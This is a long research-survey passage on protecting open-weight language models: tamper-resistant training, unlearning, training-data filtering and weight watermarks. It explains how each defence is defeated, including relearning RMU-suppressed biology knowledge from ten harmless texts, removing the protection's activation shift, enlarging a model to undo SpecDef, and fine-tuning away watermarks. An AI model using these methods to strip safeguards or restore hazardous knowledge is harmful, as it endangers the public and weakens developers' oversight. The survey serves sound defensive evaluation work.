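The designers tested PATCHER mainly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Their attacks could change every weight, whereas many earlier defences were built to resist forms of fine-tuning that need less compute and make more restricted changes. After fine-tuning on one collection of harmful examples, the PATCHER model answered 18.2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training and 91.2% for one trained with TAR. The TAR result is not the fairest test of that method, because it comes from a rival's version on a small model, but the gap between PATCHER and ordinary training is large.

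With a different collection of harmful examples, the gap on the same benchmark narrowed to 4.7 percentage points (71.4% against 76.1%). PATCHER kept a clearer lead on two other benchmarks. A developer can't choose which examples a holder will use, so the weaker result may better indicate what a determined holder could achieve.

The mathematical argument for PATCHER also shows why longer simulations help and why they can't settle the matter. During training, the defender's update should point in the direction that would best protect the model after the real attack. The relative error in that direction is at most

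η · (M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train))

plus much smaller terms, provided that the simulation is no longer than the real attack and uses the same data. T_train is the number of simulated steps, T_test the number of real ones and η the learning rate. M₋ and M₊ describe how sharply the slopes of the attacker's and defender's losses can change, and G limits how steep the first can be relative to the second. Simulating more steps shrinks the second part of the bound. The first part grows with the length of the real attack even if the simulation matches it exactly, and the holder chooses that length after release. This is a limit on the defender's error and does not prove that PATCHER must fail against a long attack. But the guarantee weakens as the attack gets longer.

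### Slowing retraining by reshaping the weights

A developer can also try to make all further training impractically slow, without simulating any particular attack. Rosati and colleagues developed a method for this called spectral deformation (SpecDef).

The idea depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Where curvature is high, a large step overshoots, so training needs small steps. If L is the maximum curvature, the largest safe learning rate for basic gradient descent is about 1/L. A standard result is that (L · d / ε)² steps are enough to bring the slope below ε, where d is the distance from the starting weights to a suitable end point. Making L ten times larger raises this number a hundredfold.

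SpecDef raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. A layer that multiplies its input by 6 gives the same result as one that multiplies by 60,000 followed by another that multiplies by 0.0001. But the two-layer version is far more sensitive to small changes. Adding 0.0001 to the 6 changes the output by about 0.002 per cent, while adding it to the second layer's 0.0001 doubles the output. Real layers are matrices, which stretch their inputs by different factors, called singular values, in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in selected layers by a number α and inserts extra layers that cancel the effect.

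SpecDef takes seconds to apply, and even with α at one billion, scores on standard benchmarks changed by no more than about one percentage point. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, some attempts to remove refusals still produced harmful answers with α at 10,000. At one million, every attempt left the model unable to predict ordinary text properly. More sophisticated training methods did not get around SpecDef in a related test on dangerous knowledge.

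However, SpecDef also resists harmless fine-tuning. A hospital could use the released model as it is but not adapt it to clinical notes. For many users, this would remove one of the main reasons to choose an open-weight model. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might slow training only on particular kinds of data, but SpecDef cannot yet do that.

They also proved that someone who understands the method can undo it. If M is the largest singular value in the defended model, an attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) by making the model roughly k times larger. For example, if M is one million, making the model three times larger reduces it to 100. The developer can increase α with almost no effort, but this has little effect on the attacker because squaring M only doubles the k needed to reach a given value.

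Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to every layer of a model with 360 million weights and measured the resources needed to undo it. Undoing the defence required a model about four times larger when α was 100,000, six times larger at one million and ten times larger at ten million. In the last case, each step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which many gaming graphics cards have. A tenfold increase in size would be a serious obstacle for someone with a much larger model and a modest budget, but not for a well-funded group.

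The result also applies to methods other than SpecDef. Under common assumptions about how neural networks behave, Rosati and colleagues show that the only way to slow training without limit is to change the singular values of the weight matrices, and that an attacker can reverse any such change with similar effort. They conclude that slowing retraining cannot give security against a capable attacker. The proof does not cover defences that work by other means.

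### What the defences cost in general ability

TAR lowered accuracy in other exam subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged across the three areas of dangerous knowledge, which is a large loss for a general-purpose model. Qi and colleagues found other side effects that the standard tests had missed. The corrected TAR model had become too wary of harmless biology questions, and it lost more ability across a wider range of tasks. It also answered some harmful requests outside the protected area that the original Llama model had refused.

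Other users may trigger the defence by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a TAR model fine-tuned for harmless purposes may perform badly if the training data contains dangerous material. A company that fine-tunes on a large collection of biology papers might degrade its model this way without knowing why.

These costs vary between defences. The PATCHER paper reports that the method preserves the model's usefulness, and SpecDef hardly changes benchmark scores. But VAA's best result came from a model that had lost much of its general ability, so it is hard to tell how much of the resistance came from the defence and how much from starting with a weaker model. Casper and colleagues list the balance between removing harmful abilities and preserving harmless ones as an open problem.

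### Is partial resistance worth having?

Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, which concerns ordinary users who might weaken a model's safeguards by accident, from worst-case security, which concerns anyone who tries to remove them. There is a reasonable case for tamper-resistant training by the first standard. Most people who fine-tune a model want it to do an ordinary task better and have no interest in its refusals. A defence that preserves those refusals during fine-tuning prevents real harm, even if an expert could remove the defence in an afternoon.

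The evidence for this benefit is limited. TAR's economics test supports it, but RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless examples, and the knowledge TAR had hidden came back after training on harmless biology material. Most studies focus on attackers who deliberately train on harmful data. To claim that a safeguard protects careless users, a developer would need to test it against many kinds of ordinary fine-tuning, including on subjects close to the forbidden one.

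The other argument in favour is that making refusals harder to remove deters some attackers. TAR multiplied the number of steps needed to remove them in several of the tests by Rosati and colleagues, and SpecDef can force an attacker to use a much larger model. Someone with little skill or money may give up, and a failed attack may leave them with a useless model. Defenders can also improve their methods as researchers find weaknesses. PATCHER is much stronger than ordinary training in its own tests, and TAR is not necessarily the limit of what is possible.

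However, the developer has to anticipate attacks, while whoever has the weights can study the finished defence and try something else. The new attack need not involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that users can manipulate a model's prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources. Extra training steps also take few resources. Zloczower and colleagues cite a principle from earlier research on attacking machine learning systems, that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000. A defence that lasts for several hundred steps therefore stops very few people who were prepared to start training.

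Because altered models circulate freely, a defence must make refusals hard to remove even for the most capable person willing to share the result. For a model that could help with a biological weapon, the present defences do not make this nearly hard enough. They make more sense for models whose misuse causes limited harm, and for developers who mainly want to prevent accidents.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers state exactly which attacks a defence can withstand, as safe ratings do. One common rating certifies that a safe will resist an expert with a limited set of ordinary tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly claim that a model's refusals will withstand a given number of fine-tuning steps. But a burglar may have only 15 minutes before someone arrives, whereas someone who holds the model's weights has no such deadline.

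## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a model or kept out of it?

Developers can keep some dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering it out of the training data. In the largest published test, models trained this way withstood about 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, whereas removing knowledge from a finished model has rarely held up for more than a few hundred. But someone with a copy of the model can still give it the missing facts. Filtering is also likely to be less effective against abilities such as hacking, which depend on general skill as well as particular facts.

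### Three reasons why a model may not answer

A model may fail to answer a question about, say, making a virus spread more easily for any of three reasons:

- It declines. The model has the knowledge, but its training makes it refuse.
- The knowledge is suppressed. The weights still contain it, but something stops the model from using it.
- The model never learned it.

Refusal, suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge can look the same to someone typing questions. Someone who has the model's weights can undo a refusal by changing which answer the model is most likely to give, and can restore suppressed knowledge by disabling whatever suppresses it. If the knowledge is absent, they have to find it elsewhere and add it to the model.

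Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define absence precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has really removed this fact, the weights should be just as they would have been had the correct answer been 1949, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, Y is the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

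I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity helps to predict the other. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

A model's answers cannot show that knowledge is absent from its weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they later trained both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster because its weights had kept some Korean that its outputs no longer showed.

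### How one unlearning method works

Researchers usually measure dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues, who introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), spent more than $200,000 developing it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

To avoid publishing a weapons manual, Li and colleagues asked about knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge or closely related to it. They also withheld 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive. The models they tested scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the published ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the published questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones. But the test measures knowledge of facts, and a model could score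 well without being able to guide anyone through a laboratory procedure.

The best-known unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), came out of the same project. Researchers still use it as a baseline, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). It acts on a model's activations, the internal signals that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next. The developer needs a "forget" collection of dangerous text and a "retain" collection of harmless text, and proceeds as follows:

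1. Choose a layer of the model and a random direction for its activations, and keep both fixed.
2. Run dangerous text through the model and measure how far the activations are from a point in the random direction.
3. Run harmless text through the model and measure how far the activations have moved from those of an untouched copy.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances, and repeat.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, write the loss as

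L = E‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · E‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²

Here x_f is a piece of dangerous text and x_r a piece of harmless text. M gives the activations of the model being trained, and M₀ gives those of the original model. The random direction u has length 1, and c sets how far to push the activations along it. α sets how much weight to give to keeping the activations on harmless text close to the original ones, and E is an average over the texts.

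Suppose a layer had only two signals, and dangerous text produced the activations (3, 4). With u = (0.6, −0.8) and c = 10, the target is (6, −8), and the first term is (3 − 6)² + (4 + 8)² = 153. Training reduces this term by moving the activations towards the target. If the same change to the weights shifted the activations for a harmless text from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the second term would be only 0.01α.

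According to *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), unlearning works when c is larger than the length of the original activations for dangerous text (5 in this example). The later layers then receive a strong but meaningless signal, so the model answers at random.

On Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model may still contain the dangerous facts, because the loss only requires the signals at one layer to become useless when the text is about a forbidden subject. A model can achieve that by learning to recognise the subject and add noise. For CUT, the forerunner of RMU, Li and colleagues changed the weights in only three layers, so any facts stored in other layers would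 have remained.

### What relearning experiments recovered

Łucki and colleagues tested whether the knowledge was still there by attacking three protected versions of Zephyr-7B. One used RMU, and another used NPO, a different unlearning method. The third used DPO, a common training method, to make the model refuse questions on the same subjects.

| Protection | Accuracy before attack | After fine-tuning on ten harmless biology texts | After correcting the activations |
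|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| Refusals (DPO) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

The ten texts did not contain the knowledge that the questions tested, so the model could not have learned it from them. The attack in the last column did not change the weights. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the protected and original models, found the direction in which the protection had shifted them, and removed that shift while the model was running. Accuracy for RMU returned to just above the original 64.4%. Both attacks overcame RMU more completely than they overcame ordinary refusals.

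Fine-tuning on biology might help a model to guess, so Deeb and Roger designed their experiment to rule this out. They used facts that cannot be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five groups, they retrained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Any improvement on the fifth group had to come from information that was still in the weights.

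They tested three methods, including RMU, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. To measure recovery, they retrained both the unlearned model and the original on four of five groups of facts, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group by the original's. For knowledge from the original training, the result was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not noticeably damaged the model's other knowledge. As a control, they retrained a model on four groups of invented names and birthdays that it had never seen before. It reached only 31.2% on the fifth group, so the facts were independent.

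For birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning, however, two of the three methods kept recovery below 35%. Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts they have taught a model may therefore overestimate how well it works on what a model learned in its original training. Even a low recovery rate would not prove removal, because a method could hide each fact separately, and retraining on some facts might then not reveal the others.

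*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness across eight methods. Fine-tuning could undo the leading ones within 16 steps. Under the most effective attack, accuracy on the biology questions rose from 26% to 57% for RMU and from 24% to 71% for another method, ELM. The original model scored 70%. Only TAR, the tamper-resistant training method, stayed below 40%, but the model trained with it could barely write fluently.

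Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for closed models, and reported that fine-tuning restored the cybersecurity knowledge that CUT had suppressed. Even for closed models, the protection is weaker than it first seemed. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would break CUT and stopped without success after 2,500 steps, but Łucki and colleagues adapted the same kind of search to RMU and brought accuracy back to 53.9%.

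### Training a fresh model on the outputs

If suppressed knowledge remains in a model's weights after unlearning, a developer can discard those weights and train a new model by distillation. The new "student" model starts from random weights and learns to imitate the outputs of the unlearned model, its "teacher". Suppressed knowledge hardly affects the teacher's outputs, so little of it passes to the student.

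Lee and colleagues tested whether distillation makes unlearning harder to reverse in two simplified settings. They tried to make a model lose Korean but keep English, and to make it lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They applied three unlearning methods, distilled each resulting model into a fresh one, and attacked the fresh model with 500 steps of training on the forbidden material. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned models they were distilled from, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

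How well the method works in the student depends on how well the first step worked in the teacher. In the arithmetic setting, RMU left its teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, and its student resisted relearning less well than the other students did. The best method for arithmetic left its teacher with 1.3% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 80% on the permitted ones.

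Distillation costs nearly as much as training a model from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights instead of discarding them, using

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

where N is random noise and β sets its strength. With α at 0 the model keeps its old weights, and with α and β both at 1 it starts afresh. The developer then repairs the damage by training the model to imitate its undamaged self. More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a perfectly filtered model for 60% to 80% of the computation.

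Unlearning and then distilling a model also takes less labelling than filtering its training data. The developer needs labelled examples amounting to about 0.01% of the training data, instead of having to decide which documents in the entire collection are dangerous. Companies that already distil large models into cheaper ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

The results on a realistic model were weaker. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP knowledge, but general exam accuracy fell by 4.88%. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the short repair phase, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a larger budget.

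### Leaving the knowledge out from the start

The most thorough public test of data filtering is from August 2025. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed material related to biological weapons. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a list, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of the terms passed without further review. About 92% of the main training documents passed at this point.
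2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those that it judged dangerous. It could spare a harmless paper that happened to mention pathogens.

The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 specialised processors. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, which is too little to be a serious objection to filtering.

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion were selected for quality and subject. The strictest version of the filter used only the word list and discarded every document it flagged, which came to 8.42% of the general documents and 9.36% of the selected ones. A milder version also used the classifier, but only on the selected documents, so for most of the training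 both versions relied on the word list alone, which removed a good deal of harmless biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also had to correct the test, because a model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest answer. They used 868 questions that three other models had not been able to answer from the options alone. In a separate, harder format, they scored each possible answer without showing the model the others. Models trained on filtered data did no better than chance in this format and showed no loss of general ability.

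They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The attack made two passes through the collection of dangerous biology, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still resisted substantially at the end, after more than ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier defences had withstood. Measured against the original training, the attack was small:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

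The attack used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two processors.

Filtering also held up against accidental damage. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. This did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge, but models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations much as RMU does, quickly recovered theirs. The evidence that filtering survives careless fine-tuning is therefore better than any available for lasting refusals.

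The models were not very capable, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the ordinary WMDP biology test, and other models of similar size do better. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so the favourable view of filtering in the later one is not independent confirmation.

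O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about dangerous biology. They expected this to make the truth harder to learn, but it did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false texts familiarised the models with the subject.

### What developers have done

When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The evidence from large models is therefore limited, and some of it is discouraging. Casper and colleagues cite a finding that one form of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the open-weight model that OpenAI tested by fine-tuning it for harmful uses.

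*TamperTest* contains an indirect hint that leaving dangerous material out of training may help. Among eleven small open-weight models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini best combined general ability with a low score on dangerous biology during 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning. Microsoft had trained it largely on carefully selected and synthetic text, which may have left out much of the dangerous material. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the comparison used only 100 questions per exam.

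Knowledge of hacking is probably harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as offensive hacking is to defensive cybersecurity.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a hacking test, and its successor, which is much better at programming, would score 80%. The developer removes cyberattack material from the successor's training data, and it scores 70% instead. The filtering has removed a quarter of the improvement, but the successor is still much better at hacking than the earlier, unfiltered model.

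In such a case, the remaining improvement would come from general skill at programming and working through long problems. A developer could not filter out the material that teaches those skills without ruining the model for its customers, so reporting only what it removed gives little idea of what the model can still do.

### Why biology is easier to separate than software security

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. It seems to work poorly for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or obeying harmful requests. A model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere in its training data, but it is unlikely to work out by chance which mutations help a particular virus spread through the air. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful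 behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Li and colleagues argue that a developer could remove much of the dangerous knowledge in biology, such as the history of biological weapons programmes, without much loss to medicine or general biology. But they consider most cybersecurity knowledge useful for both attack and defence. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw in a program has to find it first, just as an attacker does.

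A developer can leave documents that contain a fact out of the training data, but a model learns to read code carefully from millions of ordinary programs. The biology and cybersecurity questions in the WMDP benchmark reflect this difference. In an early version of the benchmark, almost half of the cybersecurity questions (1,090 of 2,225) asked the model to interpret program code or network data. The biology questions mostly asked for facts.

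Li and colleagues measured the side effects of using CUT to suppress dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge together. The figures below are accuracy scores on general exam questions.

| Exam subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3% | 64.6% | 88.2% | 81.9% |
| Virology | 52.4% | 22.9% | 56.6% | 27.7% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% | 52.0% |
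| Computer security | 63.0% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 46.0% |

In Yi-34B, the larger model, accuracy fell by 15 points on college computer science and by about 6 on college biology, as one would expect if knowledge of hacking is harder to separate from computer science than dangerous biology is from the rest of biology. But the separation in biology was only partial, because accuracy on virology fell to about the level of guessing in both models, even though the questions were introductory and covered knowledge with many harmless uses.

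The same loss could easily go unnoticed with data filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues checked whether their filtered models still knew ordinary biology, they used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, because these overlapped with the dangerous material. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their finding of no lost ability is weak evidence about the subjects where a loss was most likely, and where vaccine researchers would be among the first to notice it.

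Filtering may also work badly for narrow subjects. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models more durable when developers filter an entire scientific field, but not when they filter only a niche topic. Narrower filtering would spare more useful knowledge, but it may not give the same protection.

### Facts from outside the model

A model can use information it never learned if that information is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of dangerous biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model with a search tool can fetch such a document by itself.

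Circuit breaking helped here because it interfered with the model's handling of dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer. A developer could therefore combine it with data filtering, and in several tests the combination was stronger than either method alone. But every defence failed when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract, and a determined holder of the weights could do both.

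Filtering removes dangerous facts from a model but not its ability to help someone use them. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, since a person who can find the right paper does not need the model to repeat it. Their argument is convincing for simple questions, but less so for a long project in which a user has dozens of technical papers and does not understand them. A capable model could explain the papers, reconcile their methods and suggest why an experiment had failed.

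Better reasoning may weaken the protection even without documents. Casper and colleagues point to research in which models inferred general knowledge from scattered clues in their training data, and ask whether dangerous abilities could emerge from text that a filter had approved. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal excludes facts that a model could work out from general knowledge, and models can work out more of these facts as they improve. A model might well deduce a standard laboratory step from textbook chemistry, though it is unlikely ever to deduce the exact result of an unpublished experiment.

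Stronger reasoning also changes what a test score means. Li and colleagues assumed that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacked the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but search tools can supply that knowledge. They added that a model with a high score might still be safe if it could not combine its facts into a plan, but better reasoning makes that inability less likely. An evaluator who wants to know what a filtered model could do for a holder would have to test it with access to documents and search tools.

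### The most that restoring knowledge can cost

A holder who wants missing knowledge back can always ignore how the developer kept it out and simply teach it. The removal cost therefore has an upper limit:

removal cost ≤ cost of teaching the knowledge to a comparable model

Recovering suppressed knowledge takes far less effort than this limit, because the holder only has to disable whatever hides it. Ten harmless texts were enough to undo RMU. The real advantage of filtering is that it can raise the effort needed towards the limit. For a single question, pasting a document into the prompt takes even less effort.

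Making the filtered model hard to retrain doesn't overcome the limit, because someone who has the weights could instead teach the dangerous knowledge to another open-weight model of similar ability. A developer's precautions can't raise the effort needed above what the easiest comparable model would require.

Teaching takes computing power, data and some skill. Computing power is the smallest obstacle, because the *Deep Ignorance* attack needed only two processors for less than a day. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main difficulty. They estimate from the price of the WMDP project that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require help from experts. Dangerous material would be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitutes they used, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort spent on a dataset affects the result.

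Language models can also do part of this work. O'Brien and colleagues used one to extract search terms from thousands of papers and another to rewrite documents and compose questions. Building a dataset is therefore likely to get easier and, as with refusals, only one person has to do it. Filtering gives the most protection where the dangerous knowledge is specialised and hard to find in writing, and the least where the filter removed only documents that a holder can download again.

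## Can a watermark survive in released weights?

A watermark in a model's weights usually survives compression, but fine-tuning has weakened every scheme researchers have tested against it, often so much that the detector missed most of the marked text. People can also remove a watermark from generated text or images without changing the weights. Most users have no reason to preserve a watermark, and many lose it by accident when they adapt a model to an ordinary task.

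### Watermarks, fingerprints and signed metadata

An output watermark is a hidden pattern in the text or images that a model produces, whereas a fingerprint identifies the model from its weights or from its answers to special prompts. According to Casper and colleagues, people should be able to use a fingerprint to tell which model they are looking at and how it has been changed since its release.

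Signed metadata is a record attached to a file that lists, for example, which program made the file and when. A digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the record. This is useful to people who want to prove where their content came from, but it does not force someone who holds the weights to label what they generate. The generating software attaches the record after the model has finished, so other software can leave it out, and a screenshot of an image doesn't include it. Signing also requires a private key. If the developer ships that key with the model, anyone can use it to sign any file, and if not, a copy running on someone else's computer cannot sign its output.

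### How a detector finds a text watermark

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the generating software converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token. The best-known text watermark, called KGW after three of its inventors, changes the scores just before the draw. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, set out the procedure:

1. A function takes a secret key and the preceding tokens, and selects a seemingly random share γ of the vocabulary as the "green list".
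2. The software adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token.
3. The software draws the next token, and the function selects a new green list for the one after it.

With δ = 2, the odds of choosing a green token over a non-green one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. This makes little difference where the model is almost certain of the next word, as when it gives the correct answer to a sum, so the watermark builds up mainly where several words would do equally well.

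The detector uses the key to reconstruct each green list, and then counts the green tokens. In unmarked text, about a share γ of the tokens will be green by chance. If a text has T tokens and g of them are green, the test is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

In a hypothetical text of 200 words, counting each word as one token and with γ = 0.25, chance would produce about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the text has 90, z is about 6.5, which would happen by chance roughly three times in 100 billion. If someone then fine-tunes the model and the green share falls from 45% to 29%, a 200-word text has 58 green words and z is only 1.3, which about one unmarked text in ten would exceed.

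A longer text can make up for a weaker mark. If p is the green share, the number of words needed to reach a given z is

T = z²γ(1 − γ) / (p − γ)²

The detector needs 75 words to reach z = 4 when 45% of the words are green, and about 1,900 words when 29% are. About three in 100,000 unmarked texts score above that threshold. Fine-tuning has cut the excess of green words to a fifth, so the detector needs 25 times as much text. A long report might contain enough words, but a social media post would not.

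KGW acts on the model's scores after the weights have produced them, so the watermark is lost, as a filter supplied with the download would be, when someone runs the weights in software that doesn't apply it. Image models had the same weakness. *The Stable Signature* (2023) reports that users could remove the watermark in the open-source release of the image generator Stable Diffusion by disabling a single line of code.

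### Putting the mark into the weights

One solution is to train a model to prefer green words by itself. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) did this by distilling student models from a teacher with watermarked output. The students then produced watermarked text in ordinary software, though watermarks that distort the text less were harder to learn. Gu and colleagues left the problem of making learned watermarks survive fine-tuning to later research.

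A student may also learn the pattern imperfectly. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a detector could separate marked from unmarked text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.99 on the teacher's text and 0.84 on the student's, because the student used fewer green words.

*Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) describes a watermark that is added by changing the weights directly, without training. The change adds a random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary, which gives the model a slight, permanent preference for some tokens. These numbers are the detection key. To test a text, the detector adds up the numbers for each distinct token in it.

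This mark is also provably hard to remove. If the vocabulary has n tokens, removing the mark requires changing the weights by nearly √n times as much as adding it did. A change that large would ruin the model. In experiments, the strongest attack reduced detection to 50% only when text quality had fallen to 0 out of 100.

The proof relies on two restrictive assumptions, however. The attacker's best guess about the original weights must be the marked weights themselves, with errors equally likely in every direction, and the attacker may change only the numbers that carry the mark. Fine-tuning the whole model violates the second assumption. Xue and colleagues point out that most open models, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, have no such list of added numbers in their output layer. A developer would have to add one, and anyone holding the weights could easily find and delete it.

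OpenStamp avoids adding a separate part. Bakshi and colleagues prepare a fixed set of green lists and let the model's internal state select among them, so that passages with similar meanings favour similar words. Each step of the selection is a matrix multiplication. The developer can therefore combine the steps into one matrix and add it to the output layer that the model already has:

U_marked = U + GSP

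U is the original output layer. P rearranges the internal state by meaning, S selects the green lists, and G raises the scores of the green words. Someone who holds the weights sees only the sum. Bakshi and colleagues replaced the output layer with a random one and retrained it. After 800 million tokens of training, the model still produced far less fluent text than the marked version.

### Compression, merging and fine-tuning

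*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tests how well these marks withstand the changes people routinely make to open models, a property it calls durability. One such change is compression, usually by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, or pruning, which sets some weights to zero. Another is merging, which combines the weights of two or more related models, in the simplest case by averaging them.

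The table gives the share of marked texts that the detector recognised with its threshold set to flag 5% of unmarked texts. GaussMark adds random noise to a chosen part of the weights, and OpenMark is Xue and colleagues' own method.

| Test | Watermark | Unmodified | Compressed to 4 bits | Merged halfway with the unmarked original | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Learned green list | 99% | 98–99% | 50% | 22% |
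| Gloaguen and colleagues | Christ and colleagues' scheme | 98% | 98–99% | 93% | 23% |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | GaussMark | 99% | 95–97% | 68% | 29% |
| Xue and colleagues | Learned green list | 96% | 91–95% | 30% | 23% |
| Xue and colleagues | OpenMark | 99% | 94–98% | 57% | 37% |

Values in the last column can be compared only within each study, because the two studies used different models and different fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned for 2,500 steps on general web text, and Xue and colleagues for 1,500 steps on mathematics.

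Gloaguen and colleagues' results show that compression does little harm to a watermark, and later studies have found the same. This makes sense, because compression methods try to preserve the model's behaviour, which includes the watermark. Casper and colleagues, however, cite Gloaguen and colleagues when they list compression among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable.

Fine-tuning does much more damage, even when nobody is trying to remove the watermark. Xue and colleagues found that training on ordinary text removed the watermark, while training on watermarked text preserved it. Ordinary text contains green words only as often as they would occur by chance, so a model trained on it stops favouring them.

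Further training weakens a watermark most in the kind of text used for that training. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, fine-tuned watermarked models on German or mathematics. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked texts, detection fell from about 98% to 15–25% on the kind of text used in the fine-tuning and to 28–40% on other text. Bakshi and colleagues saw a similar pattern after training OpenStamp models to follow instructions. The detector still flagged all of the models' news articles but only 70% of their answers to instructions, so a test on news articles alone would have missed the decline.

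Developers can train a watermark to resist such changes, much as TAR trains refusals to resist attacks. OpenMark estimates which small change to the weights would do most to erase the mark, and trains the model to be less sensitive to it. Scharff and colleagues concentrate on merging. At each training step they mix the marked weights θ with the unmarked original θ₀,

θ_merged = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

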